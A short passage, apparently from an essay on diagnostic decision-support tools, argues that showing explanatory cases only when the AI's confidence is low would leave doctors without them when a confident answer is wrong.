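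A hospital could respond by showing cases only for patients where they are likely to matter. Wang and Baiocchi suggest this kind of selective assistance when a tool's benefit fades with use, and participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* objected to seeing the same types of argument for every patient, however simple or ambiguous. But the program would need a way to identify those patients. If it showed cases only when the AI's confidence was low, it would omit them when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence, which is when the doctor most needs a reason to look again.
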